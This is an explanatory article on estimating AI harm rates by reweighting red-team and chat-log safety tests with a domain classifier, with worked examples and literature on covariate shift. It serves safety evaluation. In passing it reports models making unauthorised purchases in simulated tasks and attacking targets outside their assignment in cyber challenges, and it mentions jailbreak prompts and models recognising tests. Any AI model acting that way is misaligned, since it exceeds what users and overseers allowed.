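# Reweighting safety tests from other AI deployments with a domain classifier

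## Estimating a harm rate from tests run elsewhere

Companies and outside evaluators test AI models by sending them inputs and counting how many responses break some rule. The count depends heavily on the inputs. The same model gives harmful responses more often to people trying to break it than to office workers drafting emails. An evaluator who wants the rate for one particular product often has few tests from that product and many from other places. Reweighting uses those other tests, counting some more heavily than others so that the collection as a whole resembles what the product receives. The weights come from a domain classifier, a model that learns to predict whether an input came from the product or from the other tests. Survey statisticians have used weights to correct unrepresentative samples since at least the 1950s, but their use for AI safety tests is much newer.

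### The harm rate

The product in question is the *target deployment*, T for short. An *input*, X, is everything the model receives before it responds: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far and the tools it can call. A judge, either a person or another model with written criteria, reads the response and gives it a *harm label*, Y, which is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The *harm rate* is the average label over the inputs of the target deployment:

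θ = E_T[Y]

If θ is 0.00044, the model responds harmfully to 44 of every 100,000 inputs. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same notation for a related problem, in which crowdworkers rate a system's outputs but the evaluator wants to know what another group, such as a healthcare chatbot's users, thinks of them.

The model and the judge both stay fixed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for attack success rates, the share of adversarial prompts that get a model to misbehave. The quantity such a rate estimates depends on the distribution of prompts, the conditions of the attack and the criteria for success. To estimate θ, the evaluator can therefore reuse the inputs from another model's logs, but not that model's answers. The evaluator has to send the inputs to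 the model under test and label the new responses with the same judge.

A harm rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, so readers can't use the published figures to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would encounter. In θ, each input gets one response and one label.

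θ also differs from the usual benchmark score. NIST's *New Report* (2026), in which the US standards agency introduces a publication on evaluation statistics, separates performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The harm rate concerns a universe that the deployment fixes, and its inputs may look nothing like the benchmark's.

### Three sets of data

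The evaluator works with three collections:

- a few labelled target tests, which are inputs from the target deployment with the model's responses and the judge's labels;
- many unlabelled target inputs, with no response from the model under test and so no label;
- many labelled *source data*, which are safety tests with inputs from any other distribution.

Evaluators can sometimes label target inputs by running the model on them and judging its answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with a newer model. An evaluator who can do the same at scale has less need for tests from other deployments. But labels can be much harder to get than inputs. Expert human judges are slow and expensive, and an input that involves tools may depend on files or web pages that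 have since changed. An operator might also agree to share a numerical summary of its users' messages but refuse to let someone else's model process the messages themselves.

Source data are easier to get, but every common source has been selected in some way. Red-team prompts are the clearest case, because people write or pick them to make the model fail. Williams and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "selected because they are likely to elicit failures". This selection helps testers find failures but doesn't help them estimate how often failures happen. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public chat collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use,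 and real attackers may well write prompts much more like those in the benchmarks.

Public chat logs are also selected samples, although they look more natural. The best known is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million conversations. It was gathered by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of the users' turns as toxic. OpenAI's moderation classifier alone flagged 6.05%, compared with 3.08% for a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% for ShareGPT, another public collection. The terms of access may be part of the reason. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, points out that they might encourage people to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks. A few users can also have a large effect on the data.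 Zhao and colleagues found that just 211 users had used a single jailbreak prompt, a text meant to get the model to break its rules, 3,903 times.

Later filtering can instead make the share of harmful requests too low. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the newer WildChat-4.8M release contains 3.20 million conversations after 1.54 million toxic ones were removed. An evaluator could therefore take two sources from the same project, one probably with too high a share of harmful requests and the other with too low a share.

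The age of the conversations also matters. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested recent OpenAI models on WildChat conversations that were two to three years old, about two thirds of which had at most two user turns. Even without reweighting, the resulting rates of misbehaviour were on average within roughly a factor of three of those in production. The errors were far larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most tied to agentic work, in which the model uses tools over many steps and which is rare in WildChat.

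Another product's traffic is often the closest source, but outside evaluators usually cannot get it because the conversations are private. Even a company's own logs cover only part of its traffic. The ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues used left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the API and the coding product Codex. It also left out every user who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models. These exclusions are reasonable, but anyone using this data to estimate the harm rate of an enterprise assistant would be relying on consumer conversations.

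### Why a few target tests are not enough

The labelled target tests come from the right distribution, so they need no correction, but there are too few of them. Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 and finds no harmful response. If the true harm rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^2000. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives 2000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/2000, or 150 per 100,000.

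Under the *rule of three*, the upper 95% limit on a rate is about 3/n after n tests without an event. It is a standard tool in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials that record no cases of a suspected side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators call for it. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks. With no harms in AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper limit on the harm rate for prompts of that kind is 0.57%, and even with 2,100 clean tests it is 0.14%.

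A limit of 150 per 100,000 is loose for a product with many users. At a harm rate of 44 per 100,000, a service that handles ten million inputs a day would produce about 4,400 harmful responses daily, but 2,000 tests would have a 41% chance of finding none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave well in a small beta test but give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

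Finding one harm would also leave the rate very uncertain. One harm in 2,000 tests gives an estimate of 50 per 100,000, close to the true rate of 44, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 1 to about 280 per 100,000. For a standard error of a tenth of the rate, the evaluator would need to observe around 100 harms, which would take some 227,000 tests. Even replaying conversations on OpenAI's scale has a lower limit on the rates it can estimate, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages.

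### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, most inputs to a chat assistant are ordinary requests. Some are borderline, such as a question about medication doses that could be innocent or not, and a very few are jailbreak attempts. The evaluator has 10,000 labelled tests from a red team, with a very different mix of these three types.

| Type of input | Share of target inputs | Share of source tests | Chance of harm | Harms per 100,000 target inputs | Expected harms in 10,000 source tests |
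|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 10% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Borderline | 4.9% | 50% | 0.5% | 24.5 | 25 |
| Jailbreak attempt | 0.1% | 40% | 10% | 10 | 400 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 44 | about 425 |

The true harm rate in the target deployment is 0.044%, but the raw rate in the source data is 4.25%, about 97 times as high. The whole gap comes from the different mix of inputs, not from a fault in the model or the judge. Jailbreak attempts contribute most, making up 40% of the source data but only 0.1% of the target.

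A factor of 97 is well within the range seen in practice. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations use real user prompts that have previously led its models to behave badly. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts with its rates in ChatGPT traffic. For harassment, 21.0% of responses to the Challenging Prompts failed, against 63.4 per 100,000 turns in production, a ratio of about 330. For sexual content, the rates were 6.7% and 110.2 per 100,000, a ratio of about 60. For violence, they were 16.9% and 13.7 per 100,000, a ratio of more than 1,200. For non-violent wrongdoing, the production rate was the higher one, at 11.4 per 100,000 against no failures on the Challenging Prompts. Differences in grading may explain part of these gaps, but they are unlikely to explain ratios this large.

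The ratios vary too much for dividing every red-team rate by the same constant to work. A separate conversion for each category does better, though not reliably. Williams and colleagues fitted such conversions to results from three earlier models and used them to predict GPT-5.4's production rates. The prediction for harassment was 47.6 per 100,000, fairly close to the actual 63.4, but the prediction for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7, about sixteen times too low. Fitting the conversions also requires past production rates, and an evaluator who had good ones for the target deployment would have much less reason to borrow tests.

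A better fix is to adjust for the mix of requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of tests a model passes or fails. They propose multiplying the failure rate in each category of harm by how common such requests are in real use. In one illustration, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku fails to refuse 4.9% of benchmark prompts involving hate or toxicity. Such requests make up 0.14% of WildChat, so the product is about 7 per 100,000.

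In the worked example, the same arithmetic gives exactly the right answer, 0.044% (95% of 0.01%, plus 4.9% of 0.5%, plus 0.1% of 10%), because all inputs of one type carry the same risk. In real categories, the risk varies. A benchmark prompt about hate that was written to be hard to refuse is probably riskier than the typical message on the subject, and multiplying by prevalence doesn't correct for that difference. Describing the inputs in finer detail reduces this problem, which is why it helps to work with whole inputs instead of a handful of categories.

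### When the source can be corrected

Write μ(x) for the chance that the model's response to input x gets a harm label. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a model may answer the same input differently each time. The harm rate is then an average of μ(x) over the inputs of the target deployment, and the raw source rate is an average over the inputs of the source data:

θ = Σ P_T(x) μ(x)  and  θ_S = Σ P_S(x) μ(x)

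Here P_T(x) and P_S(x) are the shares of input x in the target and the source. The evaluator can convert θ_S to θ by giving each source test an importance weight equal to P_T(x)/P_S(x). This works under two conditions, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states both for a closely related problem.

The first is *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs differs between source and target but the chance of harm given an input does not, so the same μ(x) appears in both formulas. Usage varies, and Guerdan and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for the change in the mix and call the unchanged chance "no concept drift". If the same jailbreak attempt succeeded 10% of the time against the red team's test set-up and 2% of the time in the live product, reweighting the inputs would not correct the estimate.

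The second condition is *overlap*, which means that every kind of input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Kaur shows that without overlap, even a perfect result on the source puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment, since all the harm could come from inputs that nobody tested. The red team in the example sent 1,000 ordinary prompts, so the condition holds. If it had sent only borderline prompts and jailbreak attempts, the source data would contain no ordinary prompts, which make up 95% of the assistant's inputs and account for 9.5 of its 44 harms per 100,000.

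## How a domain classifier produces the weights

If both conditions hold, the evaluator can rewrite the harm rate as an average over the source data. Overlap ensures that P_S(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in the target, so it is safe to multiply and divide by it:

θ = Σ P_T(x) μ(x) = Σ P_S(x) × [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] × μ(x)

Covariate shift ensures that the μ(x) on the right is the same chance of harm that the source tests measure. Writing w(x) for the density ratio P_T(x)/P_S(x) gives the identity on which the method rests:

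E_T[Y] = E_S[w(X)Y]

An input that is twice as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of 2, and one that is a hundred times rarer gets a weight of 0.01. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the same identity for language models that grade other models' answers, and its version covers any measure of error, not only a yes-or-no label.

The identity is exact, but nobody knows the weights it requires. A long conversation usually appears once in one collection and never in the other, so the evaluator can't estimate the conversation's density ratio by counting.

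### From class probabilities to weights

A domain classifier gets around this problem. Suppose the evaluator pools n_S source inputs with n_T unlabelled target inputs and draws one at random. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x came from the target is

p(x) = n_T P_T(x) / [n_T P_T(x) + n_S P_S(x)]

The chance that it came from the source, 1 − p(x), has the same denominator, with n_S P_S(x) on top. Dividing one by the other leaves

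p(x)/(1 − p(x)) = (n_T/n_S) × P_T(x)/P_S(x)

and therefore

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) × p(x)/(1 − p(x))

The evaluator estimates the probability p that an input comes from the target rather than the source, which is a routine machine learning task, instead of estimating either density. The odds p/(1 − p) are the number of target inputs that each source test of that kind represents. Multiplying the odds by n_S/n_T makes the average weight one. The classifier can be trained on unlabelled target inputs because it doesn't need harm labels.

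### The procedure

The evaluator first turns every input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios from raw text, so they pass each prompt through a pre-trained embedding model. The model places texts with similar meanings close together in a space that typically has 384 to 1,024 dimensions. An operator that keeps its users' messages private could share the embeddings instead. For safety tests, the embedding should cover the whole input, not only the latest message.

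The representation can also contain too much information. In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) used classifier weights to make computer-generated images resemble real ones. They warn that generated images often have artefacts that let the classifier separate the two groups very confidently, which gives some images tiny weights. Red-team prompts may also have artefacts, such as a shared template. A classifier can usually find such a difference when the representation has hundreds of dimensions, and a few tests may then receive nearly all the weight.

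Next, the evaluator trains the classifier on the pool. Logistic regression is the common choice, but any method that outputs probabilities works. One classifier can cover several deployments. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which evaluates advertising systems, trains a classifier with one class for past traffic and one for each candidate policy to get a density ratio for every candidate.

The classifier should predict only tests it wasn't trained on. The evaluator splits the pool into, say, five folds, trains on four and predicts the fifth, then rotates until every source test has a prediction. Otherwise, a flexible classifier can memorise which inputs came from the source and assign them near-zero probabilities of coming from the target. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) describes the result as highly confident predictions and small importance weights. Copies of the same prompt,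 such as WildChat's much-repeated jailbreak prompt, should stay in one fold, because a random split would put copies in both the training and held-out folds.

The evaluator then calibrates the probabilities. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% come from the target. Much of the work on calibration comes from causal inference, where the *propensity score*, a person's probability of receiving a treatment, corresponds to p(x). *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) notes that machine-learning methods tend to over- or underestimate these probabilities in finite samples. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) singles out neural networks and gradient-boosted trees as prone to this. The usual remedy is to fit a simple correction to the predictions, either a logistic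 curve (Platt scaling) or an increasing step function (isotonic regression). *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) describes using separate folds to fit and calibrate the classifier.

After converting the probabilities to odds and multiplying by n_S/n_T, the evaluator can average the harm labels in two ways:

- plain average: (1/n_S) × Σ w(x_i) Y_i
- self-normalised average: Σ w(x_i) Y_i / Σ w(x_i)

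With exact weights, the plain average has no bias at any sample size. But it can exceed 1, and any error in the overall scale of the weights causes the same proportional error in the estimate. The self-normalised average always lies between 0 and 1, and any constant factor in the weights cancels out, so the evaluator doesn't need n_S/n_T. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), a physics paper, fixes the scale in a similar way, by making the ratios average one over the reference data.

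### The weights in the worked example

The evaluator of the chat assistant has 10,000 labelled source tests and now collects 50,000 unlabelled target inputs. Suppose the target inputs contain the three types in exactly the expected proportions, and the classifier can tell the types apart but can't distinguish inputs within a type.

| Type of input | Source tests | Target inputs | Probability of "target" | Odds | Weight | Expected harms in source | Weighted harms |
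|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 47,500 | 0.979 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Borderline | 5,000 | 2,450 | 0.329 | 0.49 | 0.098 | 25 | 2.45 |
| Jailbreak attempt | 4,000 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 400 | 1.00 |
| All | 10,000 | 50,000 | | | | about 425 | 4.40 |

Weighting reduces the about 425 harms in the 10,000 source tests to 4.40, or 44 per 100,000, which is the true harm rate. The weights add up to 10,000, so the self-normalised average is the same. These are expected values, and a single set of 10,000 tests could give a rather different answer, mostly because it would contain either no harm from an ordinary input or one such harm with a weight of 9.5.

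The set sizes affect the probabilities but not the weights. With 10,000 target inputs, the probability for an ordinary input would be 0.905 instead of 0.979, but n_S/n_T would be 1 instead of 0.2, so the weight would still be 9.5. An evaluator who left out this factor in the original example would get a plain average of 220 per 100,000, five times the correct value.

More target inputs make the weights more precise. A random sample of 50,000 would contain 50 jailbreak attempts, give or take about seven, so even with a perfect classifier, the weight for jailbreak attempts would be uncertain by around 14%.

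### When the probabilities are slightly wrong

Suppose the classifier gives ordinary inputs a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.979. This error of less than one percentage point raises the probability of "source", the denominator of the odds, from 0.021 to 0.03, so the weight falls from 9.5 to about 6.5. A similar error in the other direction, to 0.99, would more than double the weight, to 19.8.

The lower weight reduces the plain average from 44 to 41 per 100,000, because ordinary inputs now contribute about a third less. The self-normalised average rises to 59, because it divides by a total weight of 6,967 instead of 10,000, which inflates the contributions of borderline requests and jailbreak attempts. So self-normalisation protects against errors in the overall scale of the weights, but it can magnify an error that affects only one type of input.

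Errors in low probabilities matter as well. If the classifier gave jailbreak attempts a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.012, their weight would rise only from 0.0025 to 0.0041. But this weight applies to about 400 harms, so the plain average would rise to 50 per 100,000.

Some simple checks would catch the mistake on ordinary inputs. The weights would average 0.70 instead of 1. After reweighting, ordinary inputs would make up 92.8% of the source data, compared with 95% of the target data. And if each ordinary input had a 0.97 probability of coming from the target, about 1,455 of the 48,500 in the pool should come from the source, but only 1,000 do. Real inputs aren't labeled by type, but the evaluator can make similar comparisons for language, length, topic or any other feature recorded in both sets.

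*Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) argues that calibration is necessary for unbiased estimates of treatment effects. Calibration alone isn't enough to estimate the harm rate accurately. A classifier that gives every input a probability of 0.833, the target's share of the pool, is perfectly calibrated, but every weight is then 1 and the estimate stays at the raw 4.25%. A more realistic failure is a classifier that separates out ordinary inputs but doesn't distinguish borderline requests from jailbreak attempts. It can also be calibrated, with a weight of 0.056 for both risky types, but the estimate is 246 per 100,000, more than five times the true rate. The evaluator therefore needs both calibrated probabilities and a representation that separates inputs with different risks.

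Another way to limit the effect of calibration error is to use the probabilities only for sorting. Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, point out that a small change in a probability near zero can greatly change the weight that depends on its inverse. They divide the pool into five equal groups, or strata, by predicted probability and fit a separate model in each. An evaluator could similarly measure the harm rate in each stratum and average the rates, weighting each by its stratum's share of the target. In the example, strata that match the three types give 44 per 100,000 whether the classifier outputs 0.97 or 0.979. Five equal strata would do badly, giving roughly 290 per 100,000, because nearly all the borderline requests and jailbreak attempts would fall in the lowest one.

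#### A bound on the weight error

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, relate the error in the weights to something closer to what evaluators normally monitor. Classifiers usually train by minimising *log loss*, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct group. Let Δ be the classifier's excess log loss, meaning how far it lies above the log loss of the best possible classifier. Let ρ be the target's share of the pool, and suppose all predicted probabilities lie between γ and 1 − γ. Then the estimated weights ŵ satisfy

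E_S|w − ŵ| ≤ (1/(ργ)) × √(Δ/2)

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ when their log losses are close. The factor 1/γ covers the worst case, in which every error falls on an input whose odds have the smallest possible denominator. Since a harm label is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side also limits the bias that wrong weights can cause in the plain average.

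Mittal and Gupta tried the method on a fixed model that predicts the next camera view of a robot arm. For each prediction, they built a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one 90% of the time. They changed the mix of 192 recorded movements so that larger ones were more common in the target than in the source. The sets contained the true outcome only 55.0% of the time without weights, 90.9% with weights from a domain classifier, and 91.0% with the true weights. This was an easy case, because the shift depended on one known feature and logistic regression had exactly the right form for it. Even so, the bound guaranteed only that the sets would contain the true outcome 66.5% of the time.

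For a low harm rate, the bound is much too loose. In the worked example, lowering the ordinary probability to 0.97 raises the log loss from about 0.164 to 0.166, an increase of less than 1%. With γ = 0.01, the bound on the average weight error is about 3.1, which doesn't constrain a rate that must lie between 0 and 1. The actual average weight error is 0.30, and the plain average is off by only 3 per 100,000. The evaluator also can't observe Δ directly, because nobody knows the log loss of the best possible classifier. Mittal and Gupta could calculate it because they had constructed both distributions. The bound does give a reason to prefer the classifier with the lower held-out log loss, but the log loss changes so little in this example that the comparison could easily miss an error of a third in an important weight.

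### Where the method comes from

The modern literature on covariate shift starts with Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which is about fitting models, not evaluating them. When a model is too simple to capture the true relationship, the best fit depends on where the data lie. Shimodaira showed that weighting each observation by the density ratio gives the best fit for the target. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) still describes this as a common approach, but one that can be unstable in finite samples.

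Estimating a density is hard, especially in many dimensions, so *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) calls it naive to get the weights by estimating the two densities separately and dividing. Using a classifier is one way to avoid estimating the densities. According to Autenrieth and colleagues, Zadrozny linked covariate shift to selection bias in 2004 and derived weights from the probability that an example belongs to the source. Bickel and Scheffer used logistic regression for this purpose in 2007.

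Two other approaches also avoid estimating the densities. *Kernel mean matching* weights the source examples so that their weighted averages match the target's averages across a very large set of features. *Direct ratio fitting* learns w(x) itself. Sugiyama and colleagues' version, KLIEP, minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the target and the reweighted source. A later version, uLSIF, uses least squares and has a closed-form solution. Causal inference now uses much the same criterion as uLSIF under the name Riesz loss.

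Direct fitting doesn't always work better in practice. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (Loog, 2021; first presented in 2012) compared KLIEP and uLSIF with a much simpler rule on fourteen small data sets. The rule gives each source example a weight of one plus the number of target examples that have it as their nearest neighbour. The rule often had lower error rates than KLIEP, and both KLIEP and uLSIF failed to produce usable weights on some data sets. Loog did not test weights from logistic regression, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best. For safety tests, the main advantage of a domain classifier is that it works with standard software and embeddings, and that the evaluator can check its probabilities on held-out data.

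Medical statisticians use the same weights to estimate how well a prediction model will work in a new population. A hospital might know its own patients' characteristics but not yet their outcomes, while an earlier study recorded both for other patients. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) weights each patient in the study by the inverse of the odds of being in the study, given their characteristics. These inverse odds are the domain classifier's p/(1 − p). The paper estimates the model's average error in the new population by adding up the weighted errors and dividing by the number of patients from that population.

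The same formula works for the chat assistant without a separate correction for set sizes. Multiplying the expected harms by the odds in the table gives 4.75 + 12.25 + 5 = 22 harmful responses for the 50,000 target inputs, or 44 per 100,000. Steingrimsson and colleagues also show that we don't need to know what fraction of each population the samples represent, because those fractions change the odds only by a constant factor. The method does not seem to be widely used even in medicine. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) screened 1,761 articles and found 18 on developing clinical models that carry over to other populations. Density-ratio weighting was one of the approaches, and the review describes such methods as rarely used in practice.

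### Two applications to evaluation

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, tried to predict a language model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. They tested four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on two sets of prompts, 1,140 from BigCodeBench and 992 from HumanEval and its variants. They used each set in turn as source and target. To get the weights, they fitted a separate density model, a kind of autoencoder, to the embeddings of each set and divided one density by the other, rather than training a domain classifier. They then capped the weights at the 90th percentile and normalised them. The score was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. On a scale from 0 to 100, the predictions were off by 1.1 points on average.

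That error is small, but the two sets had similar scores to begin with. Several baselines in the paper have errors that only change sign when source and target are swapped, as they would if the baselines predicted the source's unweighted average. Their average error is 1.7 points, so reweighting seems to have removed only about 0.6 points. Even this gain depended on the cap. At the four other caps that Shi and colleagues tried, the average error was between 2.2 and 2.8 points, which is apparently worse than using no weights. An evaluator without target labels couldn't have known which cap to choose. The sets also had to be fairly large, since one prediction was off by 17 points when each set had 100 prompts. For a harm rate of 0.044%, an error of even one percentage point would make the estimate useless.

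In the second application, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, started with 1,620 labelled ten-second recordings of everyday places and a fixed model that recognises the type of place. They had every label, so they knew the model's true accuracy on the recordings. They then kept between 50 and 1,550 labels, hid the rest, and tried to estimate that accuracy from the labels they had kept. They tested five strategies for choosing which labels to keep and repeated each experiment 500 times. Their domain classifier, a logistic regression on the model's own embeddings, supplied the weights, and they self-normalised the final estimate.

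The results depended on how the labelled recordings had been chosen. Farthest traversal picks recordings as different as possible from those already in the set. It made the raw accuracy too low, and the classifier weights brought the estimate close to the truth with 300 labels or fewer. K-medoids picks a central recording from each cluster. With this strategy, the classifier weights overshot the true accuracy, while weights from nearest neighbours or separate density estimates worked well. Uncertainty sampling picks the recordings for which the model's predictions are least certain, and none of the weighting methods corrected the resulting error.

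Uncertainty sampling is the strategy most like red-teaming, because both look for inputs on which the model is likely to fail. Lack of overlap may explain a wrong estimate here, because a set of uncertain recordings contains few confident ones to weight up. But the cause can't be identified from the wrong estimate alone. Afrin and Shihab list four possibilities: conditional shift, missing overlap, a badly estimated density ratio and too little data. In their experiments, reweighting worked on artificial shifts that met its assumptions but failed between real tasks, such as mathematics and summarisation. They traced that failure to their representation of the text, which recorded only the words and word pairs in each question.

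## Whether the same input carries the same risk

Conditional shift is harder to notice than a badly trained classifier. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they can pass every check even if the target deployment gives more harmful responses to the same inputs. Reweighting rules this out by assumption:

P_S(Y = 1 | X = x) = P_T(Y = 1 | X = x), for every input x that occurs in the target

The usual shorthand is P_S(Y|X) = P_T(Y|X). If the assumption fails, there are two chances of harm for each input, μ_S(x) in the source and μ_T(x) in the target. Even with exact weights and full overlap, the weighted average then estimates Σ P_T(x) μ_S(x) instead of θ, and its error is

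Σ P_T(x) [μ_S(x) − μ_T(x)]

A difference in risk therefore causes error in the estimate in proportion to how common the input is in the target. If jailbreak attempts succeed 2% of the time in the live chat assistant instead of 10%, the true harm rate is 36 per 100,000, but the estimate is still 44. If instead only the ordinary inputs differ, with a 0.03% chance of harm in the live assistant rather than 0.01%, the true rate is 63 per 100,000. The error is more than twice as large in the second case, although the chance of harm differs by 0.02 percentage points rather than eight.

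The evaluator is also much less likely to detect the difference on ordinary inputs. Sending 200 of the red team's jailbreak attempts to the live product would produce about 4 harmful responses instead of 20, which is easy to notice. Sending it all 1,000 ordinary inputs would produce 0.3 harmful responses on average instead of 0.1, so the most likely result is none in either case. The 2,000 labelled target tests are also too few to distinguish the two rates, since they would contain 0.9 harms on average at a rate of 44 per 100,000 and 1.3 at a rate of 63.

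### What changes the risk of an input

The model first produces a response r, and the judge then labels it, so the chance of harm has two factors:

μ(x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, r)

A new model version changes the first factor, and a new judge changes the second. The chance of harm can also differ because x includes only what the evaluator recorded. If an unrecorded feature u affects the response, then μ(x) = Σ P(u | x) μ(x, u), and two settings can have different values of μ(x) just because u is more common at x in one of them.

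There are two main repairs. The evaluator can record more in X, or rerun the source inputs on the target system.

| What differs | Does recording it in X help? | Does rerunning the source inputs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | No, if no source test used the target's model | Yes |
| System prompt or tools | Only if some source tests used the target's | Yes, if the tools return realistic results |
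| Judge | No | Not needed, because relabelling the stored responses is enough |
| Unrecorded feature, such as the user's age | Yes, if it varies within both sets | Only if the evaluator can set it as in the target |
| Users who adapt over several turns | Partly, if X holds the whole conversation so far | Partly, because the user's messages still react to the old model |
| Model recognises a test | Rarely, because real traffic may contain nothing similar | No, because the cues are in the inputs |

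A new model version can raise or lower the risk. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on conversations from the same GPT-5.2 traffic. Hateful output rose from 14.3 per 100,000 responses with the older model to 25.1 with the newer one, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 26.2 to 15.9. Reweighting the older model's results cannot account for these changes, because the weights do not change how its responses were labeled.

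The *system prompt* is part of X, so a different prompt breaks the assumption only if the evaluator leaves it out of X. But including it may not help. If every target input has one system prompt and every source input has another, the two sets don't overlap, and the classifier can separate them perfectly. The evaluator then has to rerun the source's user messages with the target's system prompt.

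A prompt can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares runs of simulated office tasks with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate only fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, so an evaluator can't measure a prompt's effect on one model and apply it to another. The card also reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it.

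A different *judge* is easier to deal with, because the evaluator only has to regrade the stored responses. But a difference in grading can look like a change in the model. On OpenAI's difficult hate prompts, the share of responses graded unsafe rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text with disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. Category definitions also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges hate and harassment into one category and warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards.

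Recording more about each test helps most with *unrecorded features*. Suppose, in a variation on the worked example, that a borderline request has a 0.1% chance of a harmful response when the assistant can search the web and a 0.6% chance when it can't. Search was available in 20% of the red team's borderline tests, which gives the 0.5% risk in the source data. If search is available for 80% of the target's borderline requests, their risk is 0.2%, and the target's true overall harm rate is 29 per 100,000.

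An evaluator who ignores search still estimates 44 per 100,000. An evaluator who records which tests had search can give borderline tests a weight of 0.392 with search and 0.0245 without it. Borderline requests then contribute 9.8 per 100,000 instead of 24.5, and the estimate is correct. If the red team had never had search, there would be no tests with search to weight, and the evaluator would have to run some.

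Some relevant features don't appear in a transcript. ChatGPT has stricter limits on sexual content and gore for users whom OpenAI believes may be under 18, so the same message can carry different risks for different users. Risk can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models, though they caution that system prompt updates and other adjustments may have caused some of this variation. Two logs from the same product and model may therefore have different values of μ(x).

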